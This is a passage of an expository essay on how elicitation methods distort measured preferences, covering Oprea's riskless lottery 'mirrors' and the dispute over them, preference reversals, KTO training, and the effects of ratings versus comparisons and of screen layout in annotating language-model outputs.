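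Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interplay between social contact and media exposure*, surveyed 866 Americans who had passed a test on percentages. White respondents who had people of colour in their social circle overestimated the non-white share of their neighbourhood more often than those who didn't. Overestimating the national share was associated with seeing frequent news coverage of people of colour. This suggests that people draw on what they have seen, and that the response scale doesn't produce all of their errors. But Eminente and colleagues added up separate estimates for Black, Asian, Hispanic and other residents, and a pull toward the middle of the scale on each one would inflate the total. They also recorded only whether people overestimated, not by how much, and did not test the rescaling model.

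In a 2025 YouGov experiment, half of 3,906 Americans read that 3% of adults would be about 7.8 million people and 20% would be about 52 million before estimating the sizes of various groups. Their estimates tended to fall for all groups, whereas simply reducing their uncertainty should have lowered estimates for small groups and raised those for large ones. They became more accurate about transgender people and gun owners, and less accurate about pet owners and car owners. In a separate part of the experiment, YouGov showed some respondents the true figures before asking about transgender people's access to bathrooms and about gun control. Their views barely differed from everyone else's. Opinions on these policies therefore don't seem to depend on estimates of group size, so a wrong estimate is a poor reason to discount someone's opinion on them.

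## Lotteries without risk and the dispute over confused participants

A pull toward the middle of a scale may also produce some of the best-known findings about risk. Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, describes how people value gambles, and economists often test it by asking people what sure amount a gamble is worth to them. The theory predicts a "fourfold pattern", in which people's attitude to risk reverses between small and large probabilities, and again between gains and losses. The pattern looks like this with $25 at stake.

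| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | People value it above its average of $2.50 | People value it below its average of $22.50 |
| Losing $25 | People pay more than $2.50 to avoid it | People pay less than $22.50 to avoid it |

Prospect theory explains this by probability weighting, in which people value a 10% chance as if it were larger and a 90% chance as if it were smaller. The theory also includes loss aversion, the proposed cause of the high selling prices for mugs. A loss-averse person may turn down a coin flip that would win her $14 or cost her $10, even though she would gain $2 on average.

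These patterns could be tastes, which a government or adviser should respect, or mistakes. It is hard to tell which from a gamble alone, because nobody else can say how much risk a person should accept.

### Paying the average of 100 boxes

In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tried to separate tastes from mistakes by removing the risk. He showed participants a set of 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. The lottery version paid the contents of one box chosen at random. The version he called a mirror paid the total contents of all the boxes divided by 100, which is $2.50 for certain in this example. Because a mirror has no risk, a taste for or against risk can't explain why someone would value this one at more or less than $2.50. Anyone who does is making a mistake that can cost her money.

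In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and the 12 matching mirrors. Participants were randomly assigned to see either all the lotteries or all the mirrors first. They gave most of their valuations on a price list, choosing in each row between the boxes and a sure amount that rose by $1 per row. The row where a participant switched to the sure amount showed what the boxes were worth to her.

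Participants valued mirrors much as they valued lotteries. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. Loss aversion is especially odd in mirrors because participants tended to take nothing rather than a certain gain, such as the $2 paid by a mirror with $14 in 50 boxes and a $10 loss in the other 50. People who showed the patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors, as they would if the patterns came purely from tastes for risk.

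Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from complexity, by which he meant the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth. He doubted that arithmetic was the obstacle, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. He thought people were avoiding the effort of setting up the problem and relying on rules of thumb instead. If so, the patterns are weak evidence of how people feel about risk. Oprea argued that policymakers should not accommodate them.

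Two of his additional experiments complicate this conclusion. Among university students playing for five times as much money, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Replacing the price list with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure from the mug experiments changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. Oprea saw this as more evidence of shallow rules of thumb. It also means that the response format affected valuations more than the risk he had set out to study.

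### Did participants understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn summarised their findings on Data Colada. They focused on questions that participants answered during the instructions. Four were about a lottery with an equal chance of paying $16 or nothing, and four were about its mirror, which pays $8. In one question, participants had to say how likely it was that $16 would be added to their earnings, choosing 0%, 50% or 100%. The correct answer for the mirror is 0%, but someone who mistakes it for a lottery will answer 50%.

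Three quarters of participants got at least one question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuations of the mirrors equalled their payouts, while those of the lotteries followed prospect theory. These participants apparently treated the two differently, as they should if risk matters to them.

The reanalysis also counted incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave one, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Even among participants who had answered every question correctly, 12.4% did, which was higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies.

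Some participants may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. But random answers could also have produced the pattern, for the same reason they inflate estimates of small risks on a bounded scale. Suppose 80% of participants value every mirror correctly and the other 20% pick a random amount between zero and the $25 at stake.

| Mirror | Correct value | Average valuation | Median valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
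| 10 boxes with $25 | $2.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| 90 boxes with $25 | $22.50 | $20.50 | $22.50 |
| 10 boxes with a $25 loss | −$2.50 | −$4.50 | −$2.50 |
| 90 boxes with a $25 loss | −$22.50 | −$20.50 | −$22.50 |

The averages reproduce all four parts of the fourfold pattern, although nobody in this example weights probabilities or uses a rule of thumb. The careless participants would also create a correlation between answers about lotteries and answers about mirrors, because they would answer both at random.

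A choice between two options doesn't have this problem. Suppose 70% of attentive people prefer a 10% chance of $25 to a sure $2.50. If a fifth of the sample chooses at random, the observed share falls to 66%. Random answers pull the result toward 50%, so they can weaken a majority preference but can't create one. Kahneman and Tversky's early evidence for prospect theory included choices of this kind, and the disease problem also uses them. Noise on price lists therefore can't account for all the evidence behind the theory.

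### Oprea's defence

Oprea's (2025) main response, in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, was that his critics had used training questions as a test. Participants had to correct each mistake before moving on and earned nothing for being right the first time, so they had little reason to think hard about their first answer. They also seemed to learn, since the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half between the first question and the last. It ended slightly below the error rate on a question that had the same correct answer under both payment rules. Errors on that question measure carelessness but not confusion about the rules.

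Oprea also examined which mistakes people had made. Only 46% of the errors on the mirror questions were consistent with mistaking the mirror for a lottery, and only 10% of participants made such an error on all three questions that could reveal this misunderstanding. By his count, then, excluding 75% of the sample removed many people who understood the mirrors by the time they had to value them.

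His other main objection was to the use of medians. Among participants who had made no mistakes in training, the average valuations of mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion, and their departures from the correct values were highly significant. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also persisted in this group. Oprea called the median a "knife's edge" statistic because a small change in the data could move it away from the correct value. Among participants who had made only one or two mistakes, even the median showed prospect theory's pattern in both mirrors and lotteries.

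Simonsohn (2025), in *[125] “Complexity” 2*, replied that Oprea had combined all the tasks into one distribution, whereas the reanalysis used a separate median for each. When the critics repeatedly resampled the data, most of the mirror medians were the same every time. Simonsohn also argued that the average describes hardly anyone. For the mirror with 10 boxes of $25, only about 3% of participants gave a valuation close to the average. He would rather count how many people show a pattern than use the average or the median.

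Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [125]*, conceded that the median is a reasonable statistic but said it hides an important asymmetry. When people misvalued a mirror, they were about three times as likely to err in the direction prospect theory predicts as in the opposite direction.

This asymmetry is real, but either a rule of thumb or random clicking could produce it. The correct value of a mirror with 10 boxes of $25 is so close to the bottom of the scale that 90% of random amounts would be too high. With 25 boxes, 75% would be too high. With 75 and 90 boxes, 75% and 90% would be too low. Across the fourfold tasks, random answers would err in prospect theory's direction 82.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as in the other direction. Oprea reports a smaller asymmetry.

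Part of the dispute is about words. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, also said that he had designed mirrors to measure exactly what Simonsohn called measurement error. If people value lotteries by choosing something near the middle of the list, their valuations don't reveal their taste for risk, whatever one calls the cause. Simonsohn agreed that noise can imitate probability weighting and that earlier experimenters had paid too little attention to it. They disagree about how much noise the earlier data contained. Oprea's participants gave incoherent valuations about six times as often as participants in earlier experiments, so his experiment is a poor guide to how large the problem is elsewhere.

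### Experiments with two options

Random answers can't create a preference between two options, so such choices offer a better test. Wu ran an experiment of this kind and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. With lotteries, people were more willing to take a risk for an unlikely gain than for a likely one, but the number of boxes containing money made no such difference with mirrors. The lottery results only partly fit prospect theory. It predicts that a clear majority will take the gamble with a 10% chance, but only about half of the participants did.

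Oprea cites contrary evidence from the economist Ferdinand Vieider, who found that people made nearly identical choices with lotteries and mirrors. Vieider also obtained results like Oprea's from participants who gave few incoherent answers. Confusion as widespread as in Oprea's experiment therefore can't be the whole explanation.

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), part of a larger project on identifying mistakes, reports the most extensive test so far. It examines the preference for sure payments over small gambles, rather than the fourfold pattern. Participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the gamble's average in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so someone who cared only about averages would take the sure amount half the time.

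In one experiment with 1,200 participants, they followed Oprea in using the same display for both versions. Participants chose between bags of 100 tickets marked with dollar amounts. In the risky version, they received the amount on one random ticket. In the version without risk, they received the average of all the tickets. In each of the main tasks, all the tickets in one bag had the same amount, so that bag was the sure option in the risky version. Without risk, there was no good reason to favour it over the other bag. Some participants also received prominent reminders that the second version involved no risk. The table shows how often participants chose the bag with a single amount in the first set of tasks they saw.

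| Participants | With risk | Without risk |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 78% | 60% |
| Reminder | 76% | 53% |
| No mistakes on the comprehension questions | 81% | 49% |
| At least one mistake | 75% | 58% |

When there was risk, every group strongly preferred sure payments. Without risk, that preference almost disappeared among people who had received the reminder or understood the rules from the start. The reminder provides better evidence than the comprehension test because Bernheim and colleagues assigned it at random and could compare whole groups without excluding anyone. People who pass a comprehension test may differ from everyone else in many other ways.

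These results also bear on Oprea's argument that mistakes in training mostly reflect a lack of effort. In the tasks without risk, careless people who chose at random would have picked each bag about half the time. Participants who had made mistakes in training picked the single-amount bag 58% of the time, so their choices were not simply random. Treating the task as a gamble would produce this preference. One participant, explaining a choice in a task without risk, wrote, "Option A is more lucrative for me in the moment than the gamble."

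Bernheim and colleagues checked this more directly in another experiment, where participants filled in a table with the odds and payments for each option before choosing. In 12% of the tasks without risk, participants filled in the table as though an option were risky. They then chose the supposedly safe option 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they didn't make this error. Participants who had made mistakes in training were more likely to misread tasks later, despite receiving feedback. That counts against Oprea's claim that training had removed the confusion, although the display and training questions in this experiment differed from his.

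Complexity still caused mistakes. Even with the reminder, participants in the ticket-bag experiment chose the less valuable bag in 27% of the tasks without risk. But these mistakes were much less lopsided than the choices people made under risk, so they can't explain why so many people prefer a sure payment.

### When the debunking experiment has the same fault

Oprea wanted to show that economists had mistaken the difficulty of a task for a preference. His evidence depended on a new task, valuing riskless "mirrors" of lotteries, which many participants found even harder to understand. They made more errors about mirrors than about lotteries in training, and then reported their valuations on a scale where random answers produce the pattern he was looking for. Studies that attribute a bias to the way it was elicited can therefore be distorted by their own elicitation methods.

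Participants treated lotteries and mirrors similarly, so removing the risk seemed to make no difference. But two conditions can also produce similar results if participants don't notice what the researcher changed, or if the same noise affects both. To show that risk doesn't matter, a researcher has to establish that participants understood from the instructions that it was gone.

The result depends on the rule for excluding confused participants. Under the strictest rule, the median mirror valuations were correct. Oprea also tried several narrower rules, such as excluding only people whose final training answer suggested that they had confused a mirror with a lottery, and the median valuations then showed prospect theory's pattern. If researchers choose the rule after seeing the data, either side could pick one that gives the answer it prefers. In the Zurich chocolate experiment, by contrast,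 the gap between buying and selling prices remained after a demanding check, so the result depended less on the exclusion rule.

Researchers can also keep every participant and subtract each person's error on a mirror from her valuation of the matching lottery. The critics tried this and found that a pattern consistent with prospect theory remained among people who had made no training errors, but not among the others. Oprea pointed out that the remaining pattern was small compared with the original. But the subtraction works only if people make the same errors in both tasks. If some participants think a mirror is a lottery, their "error" is a genuine reaction to the risk they believe they face, and subtracting it removes the preference the researcher wants to measure.

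### Whether prospect theory needed risk in the first place

The economist Peter Wakker disputed Oprea's inference but not his data. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) pointed out that Kahneman and Tversky had derived the patterns from general features of perception, such as people's greater sensitivity to changes than to absolute levels, and had never described the patterns as rational or limited them to risk. On this view, finding the patterns in mirrors supports prospect theory, and complexity helps explain the theory instead of replacing it.

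Wakker traced much of the confusion to the word "preference". Economists usually apply it to whatever people choose, including choices they might regret. Oprea explained in a footnote that he used it only for choices that reflect what is good for the person. In his sense, "these are not preferences" means that people are making mistakes, which Kahneman and Tversky had already said. In the usual sense, it would mean that people don't choose as prospect theory predicts, and mirrors can't show that.

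Oprea has since said much the same about prospect theory, describing his results as evidence for an old interpretation in which the theory summarises mental shortcuts. The disagreement still matters for policy. Wakker thinks economists can use the theory to correct people's choices and recover what they really want. But correcting for probability weighting would be misguided if the valuations came from random marks on a price list, since the people who made them might not weight probabilities that way.

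### KTO and the use of prospect theory in training

Prospect theory has also inspired a method for training language models. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, in 2024. It doesn't need annotators to compare two outputs, only a label for each output as desirable or undesirable, such as a thumbs up or down. Training aims to increase the following value:

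- for a desirable output, λ_D × logistic(β × (r − z))
- for an undesirable output, λ_U × logistic(β × (z − r))

Here r measures how much more likely the model is to produce the output than it was before training, and z is a reference point based on how much the model has changed overall. β controls how quickly the curve flattens and is different from the rationality parameter in the earlier formula for annotators' choices. The weights λ_D and λ_U determine how much desirable and undesirable outputs count, respectively.

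KTO borrows prospect theory's reference point and the declining impact of each further gain or loss, but leaves out probability weighting. It can include loss aversion through a larger λ_U, but the standard setting makes the two weights equal, so KTO doesn't depend on people being loss averse. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that performance suffered when they removed the reference point or changed the shape of the curve. This shows that those features help in training, but not that annotators value text this way. A curve that flattens at both ends also limits the influence of extreme examples, including mislabelled ones, which would be useful however annotators value text.

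Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. But when Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen compared several methods on paired data in 2024, KTO generally scored below DPO on a test of instruction following. KTO still has the practical advantage of working with simple ratings when nobody has collected comparisons, and it would keep that advantage even if Oprea were right about every lottery.

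## Rating and choosing as different measures of what annotators prefer

A developer can ask annotators to score each output separately or to pick the better of two. Both answers are supposed to reflect the same underlying preference, but more than fifty years ago psychologists using bets found a case where the method of asking matters a great deal.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave participants pairs of bets that paid about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell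 it for.

The 173 students in the first experiment chose the safer bet about half the time. But 73% of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, and most never priced the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and it would not happen if people valued each bet at a fixed amount and reported that amount accurately.

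### Why prices and choices disagree

Careless mistakes can produce a lopsided pattern like this one. Suppose 80 of 100 people really prefer the long shot and 20 prefer the safer bet. Their prices always match their preferences, but each person has a one in five chance of ticking the wrong bet when choosing. Then 32 people choose the safer bet, and half of them have priced the long shot higher. Of the 68 who choose the long shot, only 4 have priced the safer bet higher.

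Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether accidental errors could explain their data. They assumed that a share p of answers came from a true preference for the safer bet, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. To fit the results of their three experiments, p × (1 − p) had to be between 0.27 and 0.32. No share can satisfy this, because p × (1 − p) is never more than 0.25.

Misunderstanding is harder to rule out, since many people ask too much even for a card worth exactly $2. This habit would also inflate the prices of long shots most, because few people would ask much more than $4 for a safer bet that can't win more than that. In the first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above what the bets were worth for long shots and 7 cents below for safer bets. When another group stated buying prices for a different set of bets, the overpricing disappeared. Reversals fell from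 43% of all pairs to 27%, but they were still about twice as common as the opposite pattern. Sellers' habit of asking too much therefore probably explains part of the effect.

A third experiment used real payouts and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, with long individual instructions, and 11 of its 14 participants still reversed at least once. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student three times chose a bet that could win 400 points over one that could win 1,600. His final prices were 400 for the bet he had chosen and 550 for the other. An experimenter could sell him the 1,600-point bet for 550 points, swap it for the bet he prefers, and buy that one back for 400. He would lose 150 points, and the trade could then be repeated. Of the 11 people interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing about this kind of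 trade, and two refused to change anything.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversals were irrelevant to economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed explanations that would make them so, including weak incentives, confusion, strategic pricing, and participants' suspicion of psychologists. They designed experiments to rule out these explanations, but the reversals persisted and even seemed to become more common with real money. That increase may not mean much, though, because Grether and Plott counted reversals as a share of the people who had chosen the safer bet. As the example of the 100 people shows, this share can be high simply because few people truly prefer that bet.

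Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) gave the best diagnosis in *The causes of preference reversal*. They had people choose between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices. Suppose someone prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $6, but would rather have $4.50 in cash than play the long shot. Judged by her own choice, she has overpriced the long shot. About two-thirds of the reversals came from overpricing the long shot alone, 6% from underpricing the safer bet alone, and 18% from both. In the remaining 10%, the prices agreed with the choices involving cash, but the three choices were inconsistent with each other. People chose the safer bet over the long shot, the long shot over the cash, and the cash over the safer bet.

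Tversky and colleagues attributed the overpricing to scale compatibility. A price is in dollars, so people give more weight to a bet's dollar amounts when pricing it than when choosing between bets. They found a similar reversal with riskless payments due at different times.

Prices look like the faulty measure only if choices are the standard. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that choices followed the amounts people could lose, while prices followed the amounts they could win. People may have no fixed value for a bet and may instead construct one differently for each task. Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call this irrational, arguing that a rough method of pricing saves effort and usually does little harm.

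### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for a similar conflict in feedback on language models. They took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early model. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the 1,000 responses one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the pairs, answering "response 1", "response 2" or "equal". Four people judged each response and each pair. Bansal and colleagues then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 4. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of pairs.

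| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: response 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: response 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of this disagreement involves a tie. In 27.5% of pairs the ratings were equal but the comparison favoured one response, and in 17.5% the ratings differed but the comparison was a tie. The two formats favoured opposite responses in only 14.2% of pairs. Ties are common in ratings partly because about 80% of the responses scored 5, 6 or 7. An annotator who gives two good answers a 6 can still like one of them better, so equal ratings are consistent with a definite choice.

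Even so, agreement was weak. The labels matched 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance given these totals. When both formats yielded a preferred response, it was the same one in 66% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The difference in format may not explain this disagreement, because different people did the rating and the comparing. Bansal and colleagues also measured how well one annotator's comparisons matched the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the agreement between ratings and comparisons in the table is 63.1%. So switching formats appears to have caused about as much disagreement as switching annotators within a format. The match is only rough evidence that format has no effect, since the table combines several annotators' answers on each side and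 should contain less noise. But we can learn little about the effect of format from the 59% figure alone.

People don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who repeated a comparison after three days favoured the same response 68% of the time.

Bansal and colleagues also asked some annotators for their reasons. In one example, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, whereas people rating them penalised the denser one for straying from the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with dense responses favoured in ratings and accurate ones in comparisons. A few explanations from different people can't show which is typical. The strongest evidence that format matters comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats. Its ratings and choices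 agreed on only 42% of them. Differences between annotators can't explain this, since the same model made both judgments, although most of the mismatches also involved ties.

### Which model wins

The format can affect which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They had Alpaca write 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions and used each reward model to pick the best. Human annotators compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model, and a tie counted as half a win.

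When annotators compared responses, unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, those selected by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and those selected by the comparison-trained one won 45.1%. When annotators rated responses, the ratings-trained model's selections improved on unselected responses by 5 points and the comparison-trained model's by 4.3.

It is safer to conclude that only the comparisons showed a winner, although each format seems to favour the model trained on its own kind of data. The ratings put the two models only 0.7 points apart, which is well within the margin of error for 553 instructions. A rating scale that produces many ties also shrinks any real difference, because each tie moves the score toward 50%.

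### The same people in both formats

A proper test of rating against choosing requires the same people to do both. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with 15 experts on Chinese painting. Five experts in each of three categories rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, then compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on each quality. The experts agreed with one another more when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 when judges' rankings have nothing in common to 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

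Comparisons had an advantage here, since each painting appeared in about 24 of them but received one rating per expert. Zhao and colleagues report that the difference remained after they equalised the number of judgments. Higher agreement doesn't prove that comparisons measure quality better, because seeing two paintings side by side might draw every expert's attention to the same obvious difference. Comparisons also matched the rough quality tiers the experts had agreed on in discussion more closely, putting paintings from three tiers in the right order 92% of the time, compared with 86% for ratings.

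Comparisons can rank 50 paintings, but ratings are needed to tell whether the best one is any good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to determine the order and used the ratings that experts agreed on to set the scale.

For text, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 31,250 human judgments of responses to open-ended prompts, split between ratings and comparisons. Some developers collect both at once. In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere describes having annotators score two responses from 1 to 5 and then state which they prefer, with ties allowed. This procedure is a poor test of whether the formats conflict, because an annotator who has just scored two responses 4 and 3 will probably want her stated preference to match.

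### The layout of the screen

Even a yes-or-no label depends on how the screen presents the question. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to one of five layouts for labelling hate speech and offensive language in the same 3,000 tweets. Everyone read the same definitions, and a tweet could receive both labels.

| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
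|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The highest share of tweets labeled hate speech is a quarter larger than the lowest. Annotators used each label least often when both appeared on one screen, perhaps because they ticked one box and moved on. They may also have read the labels as alternatives, taking "offensive" to mean "offensive but not hateful", as some people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". The tutorial included tweets with both labels, which should have discouraged this reading.

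Annotators who went through all the tweets once for each label applied the second label less often, and Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue. In an earlier experiment that they cite, the share labelled as hate speech was 46.6% when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, but the share labelled as offensive language barely depended on the order.

Kern and colleagues then trained a BERT model, a standard text classifier, on the labels from each layout and tested every model on the combined labels from all layouts. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on tweets with and without the label, varied modestly, from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. Models also did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, so they don't seem to have learned quirks specific to one layout. The layout has a larger effect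 on the share of tweets labeled hateful, and the labels don't show which share is right.

### Teaching people to choose as the algorithm assumes

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised April 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to influence annotators so that their answers would fit a reward model's assumptions, rather than changing the assumptions, which is what developers usually consider when the two don't match. Participants learned a simple game in which a van loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then saw pairs of short paths and said which they preferred.

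An algorithm can interpret such a choice in several ways. It can assume that people compare partial return, the points collected along each path, or regret, the points lost by not driving as well as possible. Suppose a van starts five moves from its destination. Path A goes three moves the wrong way and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. Path B goes three moves the right way, for a total of −3. The formula for annotators' choices from earlier, with β at 1, then gives these predictions:

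- Under partial return, A is ahead by 2 points, so 88% of people choose A.
- Under regret, A has thrown away 4 points and B none, so 98% choose B.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people toward judging paths by partial return or by regret. They displayed the chosen measure for each path, trained people to calculate it, or only reworded the question. In one follow-up, trained participants judged paths in a new game. In another, participants answered the reworded question about a game with tunnels that sent the van to random places. In that game, regret differs from "change in expected return", which also counts good and bad luck.

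| Intervention | Target rule | Participants (intervention / control) | Did choices fit the rule better? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, they got worse |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
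| | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Rewording, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Apart from the first experiment, the groups are tiny, and the significance tests treat each choice as a separate observation even though each person made about 50. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also discarded many participants for inattention or poor understanding of the game, including 33 of 60 in the first rewording experiment. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the partial-return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in more than their training.

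Rewording the question is the change most likely to improve the measurement. Annotators could take "Which path do you prefer?" to be about the points scored so far or about the quality of the driving. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" removes that ambiguity, so the algorithm can apply the formula that matches the question. Asking "how many" instead of "how probable" clarified the Linda problem in much the same way.

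Training went further by replacing the question about preference. Participants taught to use partial return answered "which path has the highest score so far?" after being told to ignore what the van might earn later, so their answers show that they could add up points. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those taught regret. Many of them were evidently recording choices they didn't endorse. In the new game, untrained people's choices fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted partial return, so changing the formula may be easier than training annotators to follow it.

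The training experiment also shows that a better fit can come with worse results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor rewards learned from partial return to non-identifiability, meaning that different rewards can predict the same choices. For example, adding 2 points to every move raises the totals of two equally long paths by the same amount, so the predicted choice between them stays the same. But it also turns a loss of one point per move into a gain of one, so a van trained on the new rewards can score more by never arriving.

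Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could detect this failure by comparing the learned rewards with the correct point values they had taught participants. Developers who collect preferences about text have no such correct values. If they trained every annotator to pick the longer response, a reward model could predict the choices almost perfectly, and the better fit would look like progress. To detect the problem, they would need an outside check, such as using tasks with known answers or asking annotators later whether they approve of what the trained model writes.

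Training also risks changing what people value. The points in the game were fixed, so the training could affect only how participants used them. But someone judging an essay or a piece of advice may form her preference while answering, and a rule for choosing could become part of that preference. Similarly, training in how to price a mug may change how its owner thinks about it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting several sets of preferences, each with its own question and matching formula. In their lottery example, people comparing outcomes will say that winning is better than losing, while people comparing decisions will say that buying the ticket was a mistake. A developer who trained annotators to answer only one of these questions would not learn the answer to the other.

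## Repeated and swapped answers as tests of annotators' judgments

Preference data seldom come with right answers, but a developer can check an annotator's consistency by asking her the same question twice. If she scores a reply 20 one day and 90 the next, at most one score can match a settled opinion of it. Few datasets include planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental ones in two datasets that record who gave each rating.

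Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models about topics they chose. Participants rated the replies with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people in the US rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful a helpful answer would be.

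Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person had given to items with similar prompts. They used a program to score how similar the prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum, and kept pairs that scored at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

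They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the differences within annotators, and they describe a gap that large as more than ordinary noise. But if the differences follow a bell curve around zero, 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation. A high rate of inconsistency under this rule is therefore unsurprising, and the details of the pairs matter more than the rate.

### Identical replies in PRISM

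Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, people gave different scores to different replies, as Kirk and colleagues had asked them to do.

Ghafouri and colleagues kept the 44 of the 65 cases in which the same model had produced both replies, and sorted them by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes (answers with no opinion behind them), 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive.

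The scores had little effect on how the coders classified the cases. The coders asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange, so they labeled all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues cite this pattern as support for their categories, but it largely follows from the coding rules. They also acknowledge that they examined only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often people score an identical reply differently.

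The design of PRISM suggests other explanations. Up to four models replied to each participant's opening message, and the one the participant scored highest continued the conversation. The same greeting might deserve 100 beside three clumsy ones and 50 beside three better ones. Participants who wanted to keep talking to a particular model also had a reason to score it well above the rest.

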